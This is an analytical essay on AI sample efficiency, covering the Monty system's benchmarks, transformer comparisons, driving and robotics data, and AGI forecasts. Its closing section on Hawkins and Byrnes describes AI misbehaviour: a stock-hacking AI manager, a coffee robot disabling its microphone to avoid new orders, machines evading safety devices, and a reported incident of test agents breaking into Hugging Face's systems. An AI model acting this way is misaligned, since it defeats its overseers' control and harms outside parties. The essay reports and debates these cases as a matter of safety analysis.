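| Rotations from training | 98.6 per cent | 0 degrees |
| Rotations from training, with noise | 95.1 per cent | 3 degrees |
| New rotations | 93.0 per cent | 4.5 degrees |
| New rotations, with noise | 88.1 per cent | 6 degrees |
| New rotations, with noise, and every surface the same blue | 73.1 per cent | 7 degrees |

The noise included random errors in location, typically of about 2 millimetres, as well as errors in colour and surface direction. Monty's training included no noise. The last row shows that Monty can recognise most of the objects from shape alone, though it did 15 points worse without their colours. Its evidence scores also grouped ten of the objects into cutlery, boxes and cups, much as a person would.

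The rotation errors look smaller partly because of how the researchers measured them. They left out objects that Monty misidentified. Symmetrical objects, such as a plain bowl, look the same from many angles, so when Monty couldn't distinguish several rotations, the researchers used the one closest to the truth. This is reasonable, since they checked that the object's shape was almost identical in each of those rotations, but a system that has to give a single answer doesn't get the same allowance.

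A bigger limitation is that Monty was tested on the same 77 objects it had learned. The tests didn't require it to recognise a mug with a different shape, which a child can do after seeing one mug. Each object also appeared alone, so Monty didn't have to separate it from a cluttered background. When the sensor slipped off an object, the depth reading changed suddenly, and the motor system responded by reversing the last movement.

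### Learning from a few views

To find out how quickly Monty learns, Leadholm and colleagues varied how many views of each object it received, then tested it on five new rotations. They fixed the camera in one place and turned off the deliberate tests, so Monty couldn't look round the back of an object. They also left out the noise.

After one view of each object, Monty recognised about 50 per cent of the test objects. Many of the test rotations would have shown sides it had never seen, but the sides of a can or a box often look alike. After eight views, it recognised 88 per cent of the objects, although its estimates of their rotation were still off by an average of 46 degrees.

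The researchers gave the same task to vision transformers, using pictures of the whole object that included depth. They trained one network from random weights and adapted another already trained on 14 million labelled photographs.

| Learner | Passes over the new pictures or scans | Recognition after one view of each object |
|---|---|---|
| Monty | 1 | About 50 per cent |
| Transformer from random weights | 75 | About 30 per cent |
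| Transformer from random weights | 1 | Close to guessing |
| Pretrained transformer | 25 | Similar to Monty |

The gap between 50 and 30 per cent is the fairer measure of sample efficiency. Leadholm and colleagues regard only the network that made a single pass as having the same amount of data as Monty, but the network that made 75 passes just saw the same pictures more often. The advantage is real, though far smaller than the gap between people and language models.

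The pretrained network matched Monty at naming objects, which supports the view that earlier experience can substitute for built-in structure. It was much worse at judging rotation. With fewer than 32 views of each object, the researchers often couldn't find any settings that improved its estimates. The network had been pretrained to name the objects in photographs, not to judge their orientation.

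A transformer trained from scratch is also a weak baseline, because very little about space is built into it. The researchers didn't train it on altered copies of its images, a common way to get more from a small dataset, because they wanted both systems to have the same data. Transformers did better with limited views in the chick experiments of *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, although they had far fewer objects to tell apart. Networks with built-in rotation that take three-dimensional points as input have existed for years, and one of them would be a more informative baseline.

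### Learning objects one at a time

An ordinary neural network tends to lose old knowledge when it trains on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty for this by teaching it the 77 objects one after another, without letting it return to earlier ones. As the number of objects grew, Monty's accuracy on all those it had learned declined only slightly, mainly because more of them resembled each other. The pretrained transformer forgot most of the earlier objects as it learned new ones.

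Monty's success follows almost directly from its design. It stores each object as a separate cloud of points, under a name the experimenters supply, so learning about a spoon can't alter its model of a mug. The transformer stores everything it learns in the same weights, so training on one object at a time pushes all of them towards a single answer. Engineers usually reduce this problem by mixing old examples with the new ones, which the researchers didn't do. They could also have kept the pretrained network's weights fixed and stored its description of each new object, much as Monty stores points.

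Monty adds memory as it learns, which might be the only reason it avoids forgetting. Leadholm and colleagues reply that it stores about 4 million numbers after learning all 77 objects, compared with about 86 million weights in the transformer. They also cite their own earlier work, in which a model with reference frames and a fixed amount of memory resisted forgetting. But Monty still uses about 52,000 numbers per object, so a system that had to learn thousands of objects would need some way to share parts between them.

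### How much computation Monty saves

Training Monty took about 34,000 times fewer arithmetic operations than training the transformer from random weights, and about 528 million times fewer than training the pretrained transformer, including its pretraining. The paper prints the smaller ratio as "34,0000", but its other figures imply 34,000. Pretraining on 14 million photographs for 90 passes processed 1.26 billion images, about 15,600 times the 80,850 processed by the network trained from scratch. Dividing 528 million by 15,600 gives roughly 34,000.

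The larger ratio exaggerates the practical difference, because developers can pretrain a network once and then use it for many tasks. Adapting the pretrained network to the 77 objects took 25 passes, a third as many as training from scratch, so this stage alone used around 11,000 times as many operations as Monty's training. Monty's saving is still huge, but it is in computation rather than data.

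Monty's advantage is also likely to shrink as it learns more objects, because the computation it needs to recognise one grows in proportion to the number it has learned. With 21,000 categories, the number in the transformer's pretraining, each recognition would take about 270 times as much computation as with 77. Leadholm and colleagues expect future versions to merge models and reuse familiar parts, which would reduce the computation needed.

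### Whether geometry or brain-like design deserves the credit

Monty starts with a great deal of knowledge about solid objects. Its designers gave it three-dimensional coordinates, the mathematics of rotation and a direct measurement of depth. During training it also receives every object's true name and rotation. A child has to work out much of this without labels. The transformer also got labels, rotations and depth, so these don't explain the whole difference between the two systems. But the transformer has to learn from examples that an object keeps its shape when it turns. Monty has this built in, so after a single view of one side of an object, it can recognise that side at any angle.

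Leadholm and colleagues attribute Monty's speed to combining reference frames with local associative learning. The reference frames probably matter more, because Monty can use the stored points to recognize an object from a new angle only if it can rotate them.

Robots have used a similar method for decades to locate themselves. A robot with a map of a building can keep thousands of guesses about where it is, update each guess as it moves, and favour those that match its sensor readings. Roboticists call this a particle filter. Monty locates itself on an object much as the robot locates itself in a building, and Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance. They cite a 2014 system by Björn Browatzki and colleagues in which a humanoid robot used a particle filter to recognise objects in its hand.

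Browatzki's robot compared large flat images taken from around an object, while Monty combines small patches at three-dimensional locations. Browatzki and colleagues didn't measure how well their system judged rotation, and it had no way to add more sensors. But other engineers had used surface geometry to recognise objects and their rotations before Monty. In 2010, Bertram Drost and colleagues did this by matching pairs of points and the surface direction at each point, without drawing on a theory of the cortex. Monty's voting also closely resembles an earlier method in robotics. In 2000, Dieter Fox and colleagues described robots that used their relative positions, when they met in a building, to correct each other's estimates of where they were.

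Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Monty with a conventional particle filter, or a method like Drost's, using the same views and depth data. If either method learned the objects as quickly, that would suggest that Monty's fast learning comes from built-in geometry rather than the particular design that Hawkins draws from the cortex. Voting between many modules, the part of Monty closest to Hawkins's account of columns, made recognition faster but not more accurate, and Monty could learn an object from one view without it.

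Hawkins might not accept performance as the right test. In a forum discussion, *How Does the Hierarchical Reasoning Model Fit into the TBP?*, he argues that people should judge whether a machine is intelligent by how it works inside. He compares this to a computer, which counts as one because it has memory and a processor, whether it is in a laptop or a toaster. This definition makes the brain-structure claim true almost automatically, but it doesn't settle whether a machine with a different design could learn as much from as little data.

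Monty shows that the right built-in structure can make learning much faster, as the handwriting program and EMPA did earlier. In all three cases, people knew the structure of the problem in advance. Monty's programmers gave it three-dimensional coordinates, whereas the Thousand Brains Theory requires columns to discover suitable coordinates for mathematics and language by themselves.

### Moving objects, objects made of parts and the real world

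Leadholm and colleagues note that their 2025 experiments did not cover learning objects that move or change, combining familiar parts into larger objects, or planning actions that alter Monty's surroundings. The team also designed Monty to learn without labels, but didn't test that in the study.

The project has since worked on most of these problems. *The Legend of Monty* (2025), a video review the project released in December, lists models of compositional objects, a sensor module for two-dimensional input, ultrasound, object behaviours and action planning. In *2026 and Beyond* (2025), Hawkins set three goals for the following year: a larger community, a platform that is easier for other developers to use, and more capabilities.

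Modelling an object that changes takes more than a fixed cloud of points. The Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behaviors* uses the example of a stapler, which opens, closes and pushes out staples. A system has to learn how the parts move over time and then recognise the same behaviour in an object where it has never seen it. Someone who understands a stapler's hinge can guess how an unfamiliar box will open. The document proposes extending the theory, which until then had explained only how a brain learns things that keep their shape.

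In March 2026, the team presented a way to handle scenes with several objects. These are difficult for the 2025 version because when a sensor slides from a mug onto a plate, every existing hypothesis becomes wrong at once. The team also demonstrated a connection to MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, which could let Monty practise on objects that move when pushed.

Ultrasound is the project's main real-world test so far, and the team presented it as a continuing challenge in April 2026. It suits Monty's design because an ultrasound probe images only a narrow slice of the body, and the operator has to move it to understand what is there. But soft tissue, unlike a simulated mug, changes shape under the probe, and real measurements of the probe's position contain errors. The work on behaviours, compositional objects and ultrasound does not seem to have produced published accuracy figures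 comparable to those from the tests on 77 objects.

Other developers have begun to study changes to the design. *A Thousand Brains on a Thousand Chips* (2026) examines what kind of computer could run 200,000 learning modules, the number it estimates a system the size of the human neocortex would need. The paper also introduces a variant called Montyll, which replaces some of Monty's geometry with networks modelled more closely on the layers of the cortex.

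In *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference*, Bose (2026) argues that Monty wastes information by ignoring the order in which a sensor meets an object's features. Bose proposes simulated neurons that fire in order of how strongly they respond, with a learning rule that depends on that order. On artificial objects with the same features in different arrangements, this method was right every time, while a simpler one that added up the features did no better than guessing. But the simpler method is a poor stand-in for Monty, which stores where each feature is and can already distinguish the arrangements. Ignoring the order is also often an advantage, because a mug is the same mug whichever way a finger crosses it. Bose left a test on the 77 household objects for later work.

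## What AI systems in use show, and what forecasters infer

Monty can learn an object from a few views but can do little else. Leading AI models need far more data than people do, yet they can write software, prove theorems and answer questions on almost any subject. Their record in 2026 is the most direct test of whether broad ability requires human-level sample efficiency.

### What models can do without it

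METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long skilled people take on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) puts this length at about 30 seconds for a leading model in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. A model that fails half the time isn't reliable, and the tasks are neater than most jobs because a program must usually be able to mark the results. Even so, few people would have called a 12-hour programming task narrow a few years ago.

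In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #189* that they include solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, and that the model had an average budget of three hours of computation per question. OpenAI has warned that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects that mathematicians may be reading the manuscripts for a while, as Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports. A model can't copy the solution to an open problem from its training data, so if even a fraction of the proofs are correct, models can go well beyond their examples.

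Karpathy says a small group of AI users can now finish in weeks what would have taken experts years, while most professionals see only a modest improvement.

Much intellectual work therefore doesn't require human sample efficiency. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel explains that AI companies can do without it because they can spread the cost of training over many uses. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never start work, but a company can train a model on them once and run as many copies as it has computers for. If training a skill cost $50 million and customers used the skill 100 million times, the training would add 50 cents to each use.

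Knoche thinks AI could automate many jobs rapidly even if it always needed 100 times as much data as a person. He thinks people would keep an economic advantage only in work that changes faster than developers can retrain a model, and only where automating it would cost more in total than it saves in wages. Patel thinks some jobs are like this, including software engineering, where people often face problems unlike anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI complements their work.

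### Practice attempts and expert examples

After pretraining, developers teach models many skills by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. In a common version, the model attempts the same problem many times and a program scores each attempt. The training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (score − average score on that problem) / spread of the scores

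If every attempt fails, all the scores are the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only when the model already has some chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of any success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9 per cent |
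| 1 in 1,000 | 63 per cent |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 per cent |

This is why developers pay experts for worked examples. Training on the examples first can raise the chance of success from one in a million to one in a thousand, and trial and error can then raise it further. Patel says the model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. The examples are also very specific. He describes job advertisements for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings.

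Patel doesn't give sources for these numbers, and they measure what developers use rather than the minimum they need. A company with billions in revenue has little reason to find out whether 50 experts would do as well as 500. Still, companies wouldn't pay for so many examples if a handful were enough.

Patel also infers that data drives most progress, because the best closed models have only a small lead over open ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models were about four months behind. Patel argues that a competitor can collect data from a public model's answers but can't see how it was trained. The inference is weak, because training methods also spread when researchers publish papers or change employers.

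### When learning from a prompt counts as fast

In-context learning looks much more like human learning. Suppose a prompt defines a new symbol only by the examples 3 ◊ 4 = 11 and 2 ◊ 5 = 9, then asks for 5 ◊ 3. A good model will work out that the symbol means "multiply and subtract one" and answer 14. Knoche points out that leading models can also use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once.

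The model's weights stay the same while it processes the prompt, but its activations, the numbers that pass between layers, change. Attention layers compare each token with earlier ones and bring in relevant information, so the examples in the prompt affect how the model handles the question. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed in 2023 that these layers carry out something close to gradient descent within a single pass, though other researchers dispute this.

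Whatever the mechanism, a network trained by ordinary gradient descent on trillions of tokens can then learn some rules from two examples. The amount of data needed for pretraining therefore doesn't show that AI has no efficient way to learn.

Some apparent in-context learning is only recognition of a familiar task. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues gave language models examples with randomly chosen labels, so that a positive film review might be labelled negative. Accuracy hardly fell, so the models had mostly used the examples to identify the task. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues consistently reversed the labels and found that large models followed the reversed labels much more than small ones did, which is better evidence of learning.

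A harder test uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that has fewer than 200 speakers and is almost absent from the internet. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, and reported that the model could translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that models get most of the benefit from the translated sentences and little from the grammatical explanations. Even so, this is fast learning if pretraining is not counted.

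Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* questions the common claim that models are sample-efficient within a prompt. It asks whether learning to drive, finding the rule in a grid puzzle, settling into a job and spotting the trick in a hard proof are all the same skill, and they probably aren't. In-context learning works very well for a rule that fits in a sentence, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, but someone in a new job has to learn hundreds of small lessons about colleagues, customers and past mistakes, and remember them for years.

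### Learning to drive

Driving is a skill that takes practice, unlike a rule someone can state. Knoche reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system. The table shows these distances in hours, assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, alongside a learner's 20 hours of practice and the roughly 90,000 hours a person spends awake by age 16.

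| Company | Hours of driving | Compared with 20 hours | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,700 times |

Counting the teenager's earlier life reduces the ratio several thousandfold. Patel claims that a gap of at least a thousandfold remains. This fits Tesla's figure, but it fits Waymo's only if the count includes the billions of simulated miles on which Waymo also trains its software.

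But the miles driven are a poor measure of the data needed. Finished systems drove most of them, and a company may keep only a small part of the recordings for training. Many of the miles also serve to test safety. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers. Even a perfect learner would have to drive that far to show this.

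The teenager doesn't have to meet that standard either. Twenty hours are enough to learn to drive, but not to drive as safely as an experienced adult. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 and over.

Knoche attributes much of the remaining gap to the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each if nothing else needed the space. Developers commonly run leading language models on machines with about 70 times as much memory, and the brain has some 3,000 times as many synapses as Hardware 4 could hold parameters. Knoche thinks a small network needs more data to make up for its size, and that each computer limits how reliable the system can become. Nobody has published a scaling law that tests this for driving.

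Knoche also blames much of the general gap on the lack of learned world models, but Waymo and Tesla already train their systems inside such models. If world models were the main thing missing, the gap should have closed in driving.

Byrnes replies that no known algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of a person's first 18 years of experience. He thinks that if one could, somebody would have used it already, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He also rejects the idea that the obstacle is only the cost of computation or the size of the car's computer.

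The lack of such a system is some evidence for the missing-ingredient claim, but it is indirect, because developers haven't run the experiment. No company has assembled anything like 18 years of one learner's varied, interactive experience. Knoche's explanation would be easier to test. If size is what matters, a very large network in a data centre should learn to drive a simulated car with far less practice than a network small enough to run in a Tesla.

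### Robots and learning on the job

Hardware doesn't explain why AI learns to control robots more slowly than people do, because a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, using the same motors and cameras an AI system would use. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, concludes that robotics is fundamentally an algorithms problem rather than a hardware or data problem. He says that because no human-like learner exists, developers have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry. In June 2026 he added that even millions of hours of demonstrations hadn't been enough for complex, open-ended work.

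Having a person control a robot remotely is a good experiment because it keeps the body the same and changes only the learner. But it doesn't remove the person's earlier experience. Someone who has used their hands for twenty years already knows that a wet plate slips and that a shirt has two sleeves. A general "algorithms problem" could therefore be a shortage of the right pretraining. Hardware also matters, since many remote-controlled robots are slow and have little sense of touch.

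Poor continual learning is a separate weakness from slow learning. A learner might need a million examples for each skill and still keep every skill it had acquired. Current models usually stop changing once training ends. They can learn within a conversation, but they lose what they learned when it ends unless the software saves notes or the developer retrains them. Retraining for every customer would be expensive, and changing shared weights can damage older skills.

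Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the disagreement over how serious a problem it is that AI models can't learn on the job. Patel called it a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and doubted that anyone would solve it within a few years. Sutskever later agreed that it was important, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more optimistic. In a Twitter thread reproduced in Zvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel argues that large companies are slow to adopt AI because it is hard to get ordinary human-like work from a model that can't improve on the job, not because their managers are old-fashioned.

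Longer prompts and saved notes have since made this less of a handicap. A coding agent can read its notes on a project each morning, for example. Notes work well for facts and rules, but less well for the judgement or physical skill that people gain through practice and can't easily write down. Knoche expects developers to address those by combining learned world models with ways of moving the contents of a prompt into the model's weights. He thinks such a system could learn from few real interactions, but would need much more computation for each one.

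### What forecasters conclude

People have drawn very different forecasts from the same gap in sample efficiency. Bouchard's *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) is one of the most pessimistic about AI progress. The table gives each writer's conclusion and the premise it depends on most.

| Writer | Conclusion | Main premise |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | One gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI, probably within 5 to 25 years | The brain does little computation, and its algorithm is simple enough for people to find |
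| Knoche | AI will learn from less data, mostly by using more computation | Undiscovered methods will have roughly the same costs as known ones |
| Bouchard | General AI by the end of 2032 has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance | General intelligence requires fast learning, and nobody will achieve it soon |
| Patel, October 2026 | AI could match people in every cognitive field in a couple of years | Data can replace efficient learning, or inefficient AI can discover it |

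Byrnes's forecast depends much more on computation than on data. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that the amount of computation in a human brain is a good upper limit for what a human-level AI would need. He starts with a method from a report by Joe Carlsmith, who thought in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, with a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. A good gaming card performs roughly 10¹⁴ a second. Eighteen years are about 570 million seconds, which gives these training times:

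| Brain's operations a second | Operations in 18 years | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5.7 × 10²¹ | Nearly 2 years |
| 10¹⁴ | 5.7 × 10²² | 18 years |
| 10¹⁵ | 5.7 × 10²³ | 180 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 18,000 years |

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest of that year, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens. Under the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousandth of this would take one gaming card about 290 days. For the forecast to hold, either the brain's computation must be near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, or the machine must need much less experience than a human childhood provides. Memory is also a difficulty, because 100 trillion synapses at 4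 bits each would fill 50 terabytes, over 1,500 times what a large gaming card holds. Most of the synapses would have to be unnecessary for the system to fit on one card.

Knoche thinks the computation needed is at least a thousand times beyond the best consumer card. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a thousand cards could perform a childhood's worth of operations in about two months, so the two positions are closer than they seem. The important difference is whether anyone will find an algorithm that uses computation as well as the brain does. Knoche bases his doubt on methods such as generated documents and imagined practice, which need less data but more computation. Built-in structure can reduce the need for both, as it did when Monty learned household objects, but nobody knows how to build in the structure of every subject.

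This disagreement affects proposals to control dangerous AI by tracking or limiting powerful chips. Byrnes thinks that once the new algorithm is known, tens of thousands of groups could use it, so monitoring the largest data centres would help only slightly. Knoche expects limits on training hardware to remain useful. He is less sure about controlling finished models, because one might run on a single consumer card even if its training needed a data centre. In the middle case, a thousand cards would cost a few million dollars, so rules aimed only at the largest data centres would miss them.

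Bouchard defines general intelligence as learning quickly from little new data, not having a large collection of skills. The main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Bouchard says it practised for 60,000 years of game time, over 2,500 times as long as a professional who had played for 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. Knoche calculates 13,300 years from the published details of the training. That would reduce the ratio to about 580, but no real professional has practised nearly as much as Bouchard's imaginary one, so the true gap is larger than this ratio suggests. AlphaStar is an old system that began without general pretraining, so it is weak evidence about language models that can learn a new game from a few attempts.

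Bouchard's point about missing data is more persuasive. Therapists rarely record their sessions, and negotiators don't publish what they say in private, so a model that needs thousands of examples has too few records to learn from. People learn such work by doing it, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could perhaps do the same.

Bouchard also wrote in November 2025 that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. The mathematical results of 2026 contradict this unless nearly all of them turn out to be wrong. Bouchard says nobody knows when researchers will solve the problem of learning from video, and *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* likewise describes progress in basic science as hard to predict. If the date of a solution is that uncertain, there is little basis for being 99.9 per cent sure that it won't come within seven years.

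Byrnes and Bouchard agree that current AI lacks something fundamental, but this doesn't establish when someone will find it. Byrnes thinks a small group could find it and reach superhuman AI with at most 30 person-years of further work, while Bouchard sees no reason to expect a sudden discovery.

### Whether inefficient AI could find a better algorithm

Patel says the AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. In December 2025 he compared this to the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. In June 2026 he treated the plan as an open question. By October he was telling the economist Tyler Cowen that AI able to match people in all cognitive fields was "a couple years away", according to Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026).

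A slow learner can discover a fast learning algorithm. Evolution is extremely slow, and it produced the human brain. AI research suits current training methods better than many jobs do, because a program can score a new algorithm by training a small network and measuring its error. The Qiushi Engine, an AI research system, has already led BabyLM's 10-million-word track, although its lead was small and it used existing kinds of network.

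A completely new learning rule would be harder to find. Trial and error finds nothing if the chance of success on each attempt is close to zero, and experts can't write worked examples of a discovery nobody has made. Methods that work in small networks also often fail in large ones, where each test is expensive. Byrnes expects language models to help with the research as earlier software tools did, but not to make the discovery themselves. The recent mathematics makes his view harder to defend, though proving a stated theorem is different from deciding which theory of learning to look for.

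Even a successful search might take time. Forethought expects AI researchers at first to need more data than people to learn and to generalise less well, but to compensate by working faster and in greater numbers. If shortages of data made every round of improvement take 50 per cent longer, each round could still be shorter than the one before. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that AI's effect on its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be wrong.

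### Hawkins on the danger of cortex-like machines

Hawkins argues in *A Thousand Brains* that machines modelled on the neocortex needn't threaten human survival. He compares the neocortex to a map, which can show the way to a place but has no goals. Hunger, fear and ambition come from older parts of the brain, and engineers can leave those out. He thinks a machine would be dangerous only if someone deliberately gave it harmful goals or the ability to copy itself. He also thinks it unlikely that a machine would obey a first request and ignore all later ones, or that it could gain control of enough resources to stop people from switching it off. Designers can add safeguards, like the system that brakes a car before it hits something.

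Byrnes shares much of Hawkins's view of the neocortex and agrees that knowledge and goals are separate. His reply in 2021 was that useful machines still need goals. Hawkins himself says that nobody would want construction robots on Mars to lie in the sun all day. Someone therefore has to build a part that judges the machine's plans, and Byrnes thinks this could go wrong in two ways:

- The designer might choose the wrong measure. An AI manager rewarded only for a high share price could hack the stock exchange.
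- The machine might learn values that differ from the ones its designer intended. Byrnes notes that Hawkins's own book encourages people to use the neocortex to overrule the older brain, which is what a designer would fear from a machine.

Harmful behaviour could also follow from a harmless goal. Byrnes borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. If it predicts that its owner is about to ask for tea, it may switch off its microphone, because hearing the new order would prevent it from fetching the coffee. A simple safety device may not help, since a machine that understands the device better than its designers do could find a way round it.

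Hawkins assumes that machines will only model the world, or that engineers can specify their goals exactly. His conclusion is reasonable for a system that answers questions about a map, though people could still misuse the answers. Byrnes has the better argument about machines that make and carry out long plans, because he assumes only that nobody yet knows how to specify goals so reliably.

Current AI systems provide some evidence, although they aren't modelled on the cortex. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. The agents had inherited no hunger or ambition from evolution, and nobody had asked them to attack the company.

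Monty already has a modest goal of its own, which is to move its sensor to where it can best tell two objects apart. Its developers also want it to plan actions that change its surroundings, and for that they will have to specify which changes it should seek.
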